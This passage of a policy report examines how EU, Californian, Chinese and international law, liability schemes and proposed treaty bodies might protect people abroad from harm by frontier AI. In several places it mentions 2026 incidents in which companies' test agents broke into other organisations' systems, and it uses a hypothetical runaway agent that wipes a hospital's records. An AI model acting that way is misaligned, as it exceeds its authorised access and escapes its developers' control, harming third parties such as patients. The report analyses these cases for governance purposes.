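The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and the list includes none of the leading Chinese developers. Companies that sell in the EU must obey the Act whether or not they sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

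The list does not show who follows the code. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it by the time their test agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, so signing did not ensure that a company could contain its agents. But the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until that August, which makes the earlier period a weak test. The Commission can now demand technical documents and have models independently evaluated. If an evaluation exposes a fault and the developer fixes it, customers outside Europe will probably benefit too.

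The code may also have changed less than one would expect from the number of signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, and would probably have kept some version of them anyway. For these companies, the code may mainly make their commitments harder to drop.

### Products that arrived late in Europe

A company can also respond to a strict rule by keeping its product out of Europe, which leaves the product unchanged for people elsewhere. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines how often this happens across 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It finds that 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and that the figure for the UK was 7 per cent. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation.

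Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and weren't enforceable during that time. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model in the study was late or missing in either market. Companies were therefore mostly selling Europeans the same models as Americans at the same time. This is what the single-model argument predicts, but it doesn't show that European rules made those models safer.

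Apple's dispute with the EU under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, is a contrary example. In June 2026, Apple said EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made for bringing its Siri AI to iPhones and iPads (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). It gave no date for an EU release. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (ABC News, 2026) describes the dispute over who caused the delay. Whichever side was responsible, the EU rule did not change the product for people elsewhere.

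### Which states copied the Act

*Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the US think tank CEPA, found few laws modelled on the AI Act in the year or so after its adoption. In September 2026, the law firm Slaughter and May still called the evidence for a Brussels effect "mixed".

| State | Response to the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Norway | Incorporating the Act into its own law |
| Peru | Two AI laws that echo the Act, with doubts about oversight |
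| Brazil | A bill with levels of risk, which the Senate approved in 2024 |
| Canada | A similar bill, which stalled |
| South Korea | Similar language on risk and transparency, but no compulsory outside audit and fines of at most ₩30 million (about €21,000) |
| Switzerland | Rejected the Act's approach in favour of targeted changes to existing laws |
| UK, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Singapore | Lighter approaches, such as sector guidance, existing laws or voluntary frameworks |

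Norway is weak evidence of the EU AI Act's influence, because its single-market agreement with the EU generally obliges it to adopt such laws. South Korea might well have regulated AI without a European example. It paired its law with tax breaks and research funds for its own AI industry, which suggests it had its own reasons. The Act's influence is easier to see in Peru and Brazil, although Brazil may still end up with a much weaker law.

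When a country copies EU rules into its own law, people there can ask their government to enforce them, which they can't do when a company simply chooses to follow EU rules everywhere. But few of these laws put duties on the companies that build models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions they covered outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the study's most demanding duties for providers, but they would still have to enforce them against companies based abroad. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports a further concern that European rules may be a poor fit for countries with different economies and weaker regulators.

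### A year of source regulation in California

California's SB 53 has given people abroad some information by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A health ministry in country D can read one before it buys a product. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the law to produce evidence that other governments can use. They also credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, which make it harder for a company to avoid such rules by moving its headquarters.

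People abroad have learned almost nothing from the incident reports, because the reports are confidential and California's first public summary is not due until 2027. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and others that identifies further gaps: SB 53 does not require companies to report near misses, and it has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to count. A company could therefore lose control of its agents dozens of times without having to report it, if each case did little damage.

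The public learned about the 2026 incidents from the companies, the UK's AI Security Institute and a lawsuit based on general law. All of that could have happened without SB 53. Companies would probably have published their frameworks without it too, but they could then have broken the promises in them without risking a state penalty. There is no known case of the law preventing an injury abroad. That is weak evidence against the law, since prevented accidents seldom leave a record.

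The incidents led California to go further. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). A month later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards. If California adopts binding minimum standards, it will fill the largest gap in SB 53 for users everywhere.

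At the federal level, Slaughter and May describes only a voluntary scheme, in which companies give the government access to "covered frontier models" before release. The firm suggests that such outside testing could be more effective than the AI Act, which mostly leaves testing to companies.

California has no similar power over developers in China, and China's own rules don't cover services offered only overseas. Almost all the evidence on regulating AI where it is developed therefore comes from the United States, one of the two leading countries.

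### Export controls

Governments can use export controls to try to protect people abroad, because the controls limit what leaves a country. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department cited human rights abuses as well as military uses when it introduced the controls, so protecting people in China was one of the stated aims.

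Later decisions suggest that national advantage mattered more. A rule from January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including many countries that posed no military threat. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the sales, a payment to the US government that does not make the chips less useful for surveillance.

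Without the US chip controls, Chinese companies would probably have had more computing power sooner. They might then have built better surveillance systems, or released open-weight models that were more useful to criminals, so the controls may have protected some people in other countries. But the controls don't require anyone who can buy the chips to build safer AI, and they leave countries that would have bought Chinese AI more dependent on American suppliers.

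China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to its export list, banning 14 and restricting 26. Of these, 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Chinese analysts told the newspaper that the list protects national security and keeps core technology from leaving the country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

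The draft has two large exemptions. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) explains the first exemption as a distinction between transferring a technology and providing a service.

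That distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep rivals from copying Chinese technology, because a customer who only sends questions to a model never receives a copy of it. It makes little sense as protection for people abroad, because a fraudster can do as much harm through a website as with a private copy, and a gang can still download an open-weight model. China's commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, and officials could refuse to license a sale to an abusive police force. But the bans that Global Times describes concern China's own data and infrastructure, not how a foreign buyer would treat people. The draft would change little about the risks most people abroad face. The exemptions benefit honest users, including the programmer in country D who wants to run an open model.

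Export controls can also leave foreigners less safe. In June 2026 the US barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw both. At the time, cybersecurity defenders were using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

### Protection that others can withdraw

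People abroad cannot insist on this protection, and nobody asked them to agree to it. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects to treating companies' compliance with EU rules as proof that the rules are legitimate. Companies comply to keep their European customers, which does not mean that anyone else has consented.

*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how EU rules could spread to a small country. A Guatemalan company that wants to sell AI in Europe has to meet EU requirements. Once it has paid to do so, it has a reason to press its own government for the same rules, so that its local competitors bear the same costs. Guatemala could then adopt a law modeled on the EU's mainly because its exporters wanted one. The law might still be good, and Guatemalans could at least vote to change it.

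Foreigners also have no part in decisions to weaken the rules. When EU legislators postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027, they did not have to consult patients elsewhere, who lost whatever benefit they would have gained from better medical software. A 2025 proposal in the US Congress would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as CEPA's *The Washington Effect* recounts. If it had passed, California might never have been able to enforce SB 53.

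Both kinds of civilian rule largely do not cover defence use. CFG's *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) observes that contract negotiations, executive orders and court injunctions govern military AI in practice. Armed forces may still benefit from civilian safety work, because they often buy versions of commercial models. A model that makes fewer mistakes could spare some civilians if officers rely on it to check targets.

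## What international law already requires, and who compensates victims abroad

The EU and California can withdraw whatever protection their rules give to people abroad. A duty under international law would be harder to withdraw, and one already exists for pollution. Under this "due diligence" duty, a state must take reasonable steps to stop activity under its jurisdiction from seriously harming other states. There is a good argument that the duty covers AI too, but the United States has rejected a similar claim about cyberattacks. A state that breaches the duty may also never compensate the people it failed to protect.

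### How the duty developed

The duty grew out of a dispute over fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, which damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. Canada agreed to pay $350,000, and an arbitration tribunal later awarded another $78,000 and required the smelter to control its emissions. In its final decision, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause injury by fumes in another state. The rule applied only if the injury was serious and shown by clear and convincing evidence.

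The Corfu Channel case of 1949 extended the idea beyond pollution. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The Court said that controlling a territory does not by itself prove that a state knows what happens there. But a victim state cannot search another country for evidence, so the Court let Britain rely more heavily on inference. A country would have the same difficulty gathering evidence if a foreign AI agent attacked one of its hospitals.

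In 2001 the International Law Commission, which drafts and codifies international law for the UN, set out steps for meeting this duty. Its articles on preventing transboundary harm cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad through their "physical consequences". Under the articles, the state where the activity takes place must require prior authorisation and a risk assessment, and must notify and consult the states it could affect. It must also give people access to its courts without discriminating by nationality, residence or place of injury. Governments never made the articles into a treaty, so the articles bind states only where they reflect customary law.

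The International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion in July 2025. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct damage from one country to another. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of states to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes that due diligence in meeting national climate pledges includes regulating private actors. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, so a country can object even if others suffer more. JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) notes that the opinion is not legally binding, but it is the fullest account of what due diligence involves.

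### The duty applied to a hospital

Suppose the runaway agent from country A wipes the records of a large hospital in country D, and several patients miss treatment. Taken together, the rulings and articles suggest four questions:

1. Did A know of the risk, or should it have known?
2. Was the possible harm significant?
3. Did A take the measures reasonably available to it?
4. Did A notify and consult the states at risk?

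Until the test incidents of summer 2026, A could have called such a break-in speculative. A did not have to foresee which hospital an agent would attack.

The harm to the patients is probably significant. The Commission's commentary sets a fairly low threshold: harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. The International Court of Justice considers probability and severity together, so a small chance of a disaster can be enough. The theft of a few hundred rows of data might not meet the threshold.

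A could still object that the duty doesn't apply to AI. The Commission was thinking of dams and factories when it wrote of "physical consequences", and deleting files over a network may not qualify, although the patients' injuries are physical. The 2025 opinion concerns the environment, so D would have to rely on the broader principle in Corfu Channel. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, gives D's position qualified support in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*. It says the law "arguably" requires states to try to prevent AI agents from harming companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it.

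The closest comparison is hacking, and governments disagree about whether international law imposes a due diligence duty in cyberspace. France, Germany and Japan accept that it does. Britain and Israel doubt it, and in 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not found enough state practice to support such a duty. Under a voluntary UN norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations.

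If the duty does apply, A must have used the means reasonably available to it to prevent the attack, even if it didn't succeed. The International Court of Justice expects more of states with greater capabilities, and it expects "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules. If A were the United States, California's SB 53 and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI would count in A's favour, because international law treats the acts of a constituent state as the country's own. D could reply that SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, and that a rich country with most of the leading developers could do much more.

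The American record is weakest on warning other countries, because California and Illinois do not provide for passing incident reports to foreign governments. If American officials learned that an agent had entered a hospital's network in D and told nobody there, D's complaint would closely resemble Britain's against Albania. Legislators could easily fix this by letting officials warn foreign governments and requiring them to do so when lives are at risk.

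D might prove a breach and still receive no compensation. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. It awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the killings by acting. D would likewise have to show that better regulation would have kept the agent out of the hospital. This would be easier to show if A had ignored a specific warning about that model.

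### When a company's act counts as the state's

The intrusion itself normally doesn't count as A's act, so D's claim has to rely on A's failure to prevent it, which makes the claim more complicated. Under a separate set of articles that the Commission finished in 2001, a company's conduct counts as the state's in three main situations: the company is using governmental powers granted by law, it is acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

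A state's control over a private group is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But it did not treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government does not become responsible for everything an AI company's agents do just by giving the company a licence, a subsidy or a large contract.

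The answer is different when a government runs the agent, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in its tests. A state is responsible for the actions of its own bodies, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their instructions. No court has decided whether this rule covers software that exceeds its instructions, but Britain would find it hard to deny responsibility for a program its own officials were running.

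A 1967 space treaty makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space, and a 1972 convention requires the launching state to pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. No treaty gives states similar responsibility for AI companies.

### Whether human rights reach the patients

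Human rights treaties could help the patients more directly because they give rights to individuals. But the treaties bind states, not companies, and states owe duties mainly to people within their "jurisdiction". International bodies disagree about how far jurisdiction extends when the victim is abroad.

The European Court of Human Rights usually decides whether a state had jurisdiction by asking whether it controlled the territory or the person. In 2024 it rejected a climate claim that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. The patients in D would probably lose for the same reason.

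Victims abroad would do better under a 2017 advisory opinion from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which looks instead at who controlled the activity that caused the harm. The court held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity began on its territory or was under its control. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, similarly holds that a state's duties regarding the right to life extend to people abroad if its activities affect that right in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

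The favourable views carry the least weight in the countries where most developers are based. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and it reads the UN treaty as covering only people on its own territory. China signed the UN treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it.

### Whether states must already regulate catastrophic risk

Three law professors in Hong Kong, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, use the right to life to reach a much larger conclusion. They argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument runs as follows:

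1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, but so many are worried that the threat counts as serious and irreversible.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing action against such a threat.
3. This is a general principle of international law, so it applies outside environmental law.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from foreseeable dangers, including those that private companies create, and human rights bodies increasingly interpret this duty in a precautionary way.
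5. States must therefore regulate AI development before anyone has proved that it is dangerous.

International courts have already found that states must guard against some dangerous activities. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks". The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous sites such as a rubbish tip and a reservoir. Druzin and colleagues infer from such cases that states must license and supervise dangerous activities, investigate deaths and provide a remedy.

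The most doubtful step in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* is its reliance on the precautionary principle, whose legal status is unsettled. In the paper, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel finding that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. They also cite one scholar who thinks the principle applies only to the environment, and another, James Crawford, who describes a weaker version that permits states to regulate early but does not compel them to. They would go further and make developers prove that their products are safe, though they concede that this reading lacks enough international support.

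In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice included precautionary measures, where necessary, among the elements of due diligence, and held that a more serious possible harm calls for more care. If due diligence covers AI at all, a state therefore has to take a small chance of catastrophe seriously, whether or not precaution is binding on its own. But the Court set a strict standard for climate change partly because that risk was "indisputably established", which the risk of extinction from AI is not. The risk that an agent will break into a hospital's network is much better established, so D would hardly need the precautionary principle.

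The right to life may also require a more definite danger than the argument assumes. In cases about threats to particular people, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues rely instead on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered a danger from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on AI.

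Jurisdiction matters less for the risk of extinction than in the hospital case, because extinction would also kill the state's own residents. Those residents could invoke the right to life at home without relying on any rule about people abroad. The dispute over jurisdiction is decisive only for disasters that mostly hurt foreigners.

Even if the duty exists, it may not require much. The usual statement of the precautionary principle, from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, refers only to "cost-effective measures". Critics say that early regulation would give up large and certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues answer that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reach a goal, not that the goal itself must pass a cost-benefit test. But they leave the form of regulation open, so the United States could point to the state laws on frontier models and claim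 that it already complies.

No court could easily settle the matter. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Neither country lets individuals bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee. D could respond with countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes to A, but a small country would have little to suspend. Just Security notes that the UN Security Council can also compel a state to act but is often paralysed. The United States and China both have a veto there.

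Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, published on September 16, nevertheless argue that lawyers should respond to technology leaders' own warnings about AI with urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, had earlier helped create the Oxford Process, in which experts issued statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations, such as attacks on healthcare. More than 100 experts signed each statement. Harvard Law School reports that Koh's group planned to address AI as well, and that the UN had quoted its work.

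Koh says governments tend to accept legal norms that someone has firmly declared. That is plausible for undecided governments. A statement on AI might persuade Kenya or Brazil to adopt D's reading of due diligence, and widespread agreement can slowly become customary law. The statement is less likely to persuade the United States, which has already considered a due diligence duty in cyberspace and declined to accept it.

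### Suing the company

The patients could not easily sue country A themselves. D's courts would normally have to dismiss the case, because states have immunity from foreign courts for acts of government, including decisions about how to regulate. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that individuals can bring international claims only where a particular treaty allows it. D's government could claim on the patients' behalf, but it might not want a quarrel with A, and traditional rules let it keep any money it wins. The patients' better option is to sue the company, in D or in A.

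A court in the country where the harm originated may decline to hear foreign victims' claims if they can sue at home. In 1991 California's Supreme Court considered claims from Norwegian and Swedish families whose relatives had died after heart valves made in California failed. It let the manufacturer halt the cases so that the families could sue in Scandinavia, and it gave their choice of court less weight than a Californian's. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the Commission's article on equal access to courts. In the EU, by contrast, national courts must generally hear claims against companies based in their own country.

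The court must then choose which country's law to apply. Tran notes that this is usually the law of the place where the injury happened, and EU courts generally follow the same rule. This rule can prevent foreigners from relying on stricter law in the developer's country. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for instance, covers software and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in complex cases, presume that a product was defective. A patient in Nairobi who sued a German developer in Berlin would probably have to rely on Kenyan law instead.

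Proving a claim is difficult even for victims at home. Tran explains that under ordinary liability law, a claimant is expected to identify who was careless and trace the injury to that person. An AI system's reasoning may be opaque, several companies may have built parts of it, and its behaviour may have changed since its release. The hospital could show that an intruder had wiped its records, but it would need logs held in A to show that the intruder was an agent, which model it ran on and what its developer should have done differently. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

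If the patients win in D, they still have to collect the damages, and the company may have no money there. Few countries outside Europe have joined the 2019 Hague convention on enforcing foreign judgments. California courts will enforce many foreign judgments under state law, but they can refuse if the foreign court had no proper authority over the defendant. A company that had never sold anything in D could raise that objection.

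Villagers in Ecuador faced all of these problems in a long dispute over oil pollution. An American court dismissed their case against Texaco at the company's request, partly because Ecuador was the better place to hear it. Ecuador's courts later ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay them about $9.5 billion, but Chevron had no significant assets in the country. An American judge then found that the villagers' lawyers had won the judgment through fraud and barred them from collecting it in the United States. The fraud makes the case unusual, but an honest claimant would also have had to pursue Chevron abroad.

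Governments can have trouble collecting compensation too. In 1949, the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the Corfu Channel deaths and damage, but the two countries did not settle the debt until 1992.

### Insurance, channelling and pooled funds

Other dangerous industries have schemes that avoid much of this litigation. To work out which scheme would suit AI, Tran borrows a classification from the political scientist Louis Pauly that sorts risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes.

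| Type of risk | Example | Who tends to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, short-term | A chatbot's error costs a customer money | Private insurers |
| Simple, long-term | A nuclear accident | Private insurers, then governments |
| Complex, fast | A financial crash, or an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Governments acting together |
| Complex, slow | Environmental decline, or AI that gradually degrades public knowledge | No reliable source |

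The attack on one hospital is close to the simple, short-term type, because the victims are identifiable and a court can estimate their losses. Insurers have begun to sell cover for some AI errors. But Tran warns that insurance markets are weak in many countries, and that AI won't stay in one category. The same fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of hospitals in a day.

Nuclear power has the most developed scheme for compensating victims of accidents that cross borders. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable, so victims must prove that the accident caused their loss but not that anyone was careless. Because the convention makes only the operator liable, victims don't have to work out whether a supplier or designer was at fault. Their claims generally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The operator is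 liable even if terrorists caused the accident.

Tran gives the current minimums for compensation as €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country where the plant is and €300 million from the member states together, for a total of €1.5 billion per accident. A supplementary convention supports the two public contributions. Claims for property damage generally expire after 10 years, and claims for death or injury after 30.

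These sums are small compared with the losses from a major disaster. The operator of the Fukushima plant in Japan, which is outside the Paris system, has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation with government support, at least 30 times the Paris total. If a faulty AI model cost 10,000 hospitals €500,000 each, the loss would be €5 billion, and a fund of €1.5 billion would cover 30% of it.

Victims abroad may get nothing if the country responsible has not joined a liability convention. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to western Europe. West Germany compensated its own farmers for the crops and milk they could not sell.

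Channelling would also be harder for AI, because there is no obvious equivalent of the plant operator. Making the developer in A liable would give the patients a defendant that has money and can make the model safer. Making the customer in C liable could bankrupt a small firm that had no way to find the fault. Tran thinks it is nearly impossible to choose fairly when so many companies contribute to a system. Germany and Austria made a related objection to the nuclear rules, which can let a careless supplier escape liability. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because a developer that had to pay for harm strangers caused with altered copies might stop publishing models.

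The COVID-19 vaccine compensation scheme was much simpler for victims. COVAX, the international programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, offered no-fault compensation in 92 of them. People with serious injuries could apply for a lump sum without going to court, but had to give up other claims if they accepted it. Donors paid for the scheme through a small charge on each dose. Tran points out that such schemes can work even where courts barely function.

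The objection to copying publicly funded vaccine compensation for AI is that public money would protect private profits. Vaccines protected whole populations in an emergency, whereas most AI is a commercial product. If governments paid for the damage, developers would have less reason to prevent it. Tran finds more support for public funding where the state is closely involved, for example by deploying a system itself.

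The compensation system for oil spills may offer a way around this objection. A tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit, and an international fund pays some of the rest, up to a combined total of a little under $300 million per spill. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund, so the money comes mostly from the industry rather than taxpayers. The fund can also compensate victims when nobody can identify the tanker. An AI fund with a similar rule could compensate a hospital attacked by an anonymous gang, if the hospital could show that AI was involved. The largest developers could contribute according to their revenue or the computing power they use.

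Neither the United States nor mainland China belongs to the Paris Convention or the oil fund. An AI fund without them would lack contributions from most of the leading developers, unless its members levied AI sales in their own markets. But the United States has its own laws on nuclear accidents and oil spills. Congress passed its nuclear law, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957, three years before the Paris Convention. The act required operators to buy private insurance, initially capped at $50 million to $65 million, and the federal government guaranteed further coverage. California could likewise require its AI developers to carry insurance that pays victims in any country, without waiting for a treaty.

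## International institutions that have been proposed, and what older treaties suggest

A California insurance rule would not bind developers in China, and Congress could overrule it. Supporters of international institutions want protection that doesn't depend on one legislature. Their proposals differ mainly in what outsiders would check: a country's laws, a company's data centres or the location of nearly every advanced AI chip.

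### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Each country would adopt laws that met agreed minimum standards. The organisation would check those laws and how well the country enforced them, much as reviewers already do for money-laundering laws. In one version, a country would have to license companies that train large models, any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Those data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies. For countries that lack experts, the organisation could monitor companies itself.

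The penalty would be loss of trade. Certified countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them AI chips. In a stricter version, a country that didn't impose these bans would lose its own certificate. That rule addresses a common weakness of treaties, where each government leaves it to the others to punish a violator.

Certification could also close the export gaps in European and Chinese law. If the standards required every member to regulate exports, neither the EU nor China could get a certificate until it changed its rules. Trager and colleagues don't propose this standard, but their design would allow it. They left out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because they expected agreement on that to be slower and harder.

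Later proposals call for more direct checks on developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends strict oversight of models above a computing threshold, with audits of the models, the developer's security and its management. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in July 2026 that included independent testing and a US-led body. Such a body could start sooner than a global one, but people abroad would have to trust the United States to be strict with its own companies.

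### Lessons from aviation and the ozone layer

Trager and colleagues based their design partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground an aircraft, but national regulators penalize countries that fall short by restricting their airlines. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Mexico, which meant Mexican airlines could keep their US routes but not add new ones. Mexico reformed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

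Audits by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) work because airlines need permission to land, so a country that wants foreign routes has to let foreigners judge its regulators. Countries that fail an audit also get help. After ICAO found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

A good rating doesn't prevent mistakes. The FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two of them crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. Other countries could protect their passengers because they had kept the power to refuse American aircraft. An AI treaty that required members to accept every model from a certified country would take that power away.

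The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best-known case of trade measures supporting a treaty. Its parties agreed to stop trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, as well as help from a fund that has approved more than $4 billion. Every UN member state eventually joined, and the world has phased out nearly 99 per cent of the chemicals. Nobody can say how much the trade measures contributed, since companies had also found substitutes.

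Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others to support trade penalties. The study found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, except those on trade and finance. For treaties on other subjects, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. That is encouraging for certification, but it doesn't show that a trade ban would make an AI treaty work.

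An AI trade ban would also be harder to use. The United States and western Europe made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and belonged to the protocol from the start, so the threat of a ban fell on smaller producers. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, members would have to give up American AI and everything made with it, which few would do. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but they can't tell whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified AI model.

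### An inspection agency for data centres

Other proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the founders of OpenAI have both called for a similar body for AI, as Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues note in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025).

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out five phases. Governments would test frontier models, build up the existing network of national AI safety institutes, agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance, and then try out inspections of data centres. A separate agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would control the most advanced chips. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access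 to peaceful nuclear technology.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and International Atomic Energy Agency staff make about 3,000 inspections and other checks a year. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, probably fewer than would have them without the treaty. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared, and the agency learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. More than 140 countries have since accepted wider inspections. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

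Punishment has been slow because the IAEA can only report a violator to the UN Security Council. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

The nuclear system is also a poor guide to inspecting powerful states. The NPT lets the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain keep their weapons, and the IAEA inspects only what those five choose to offer. An AI agency on the same terms would exempt the United States and China from mandatory inspection. Trager and colleagues add that the five share an interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge. Partly for this reason, Trager and colleagues' own design leaves the inspection of leading companies to home regulators. Foreign inspectors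 might learn how to build the models they were checking.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

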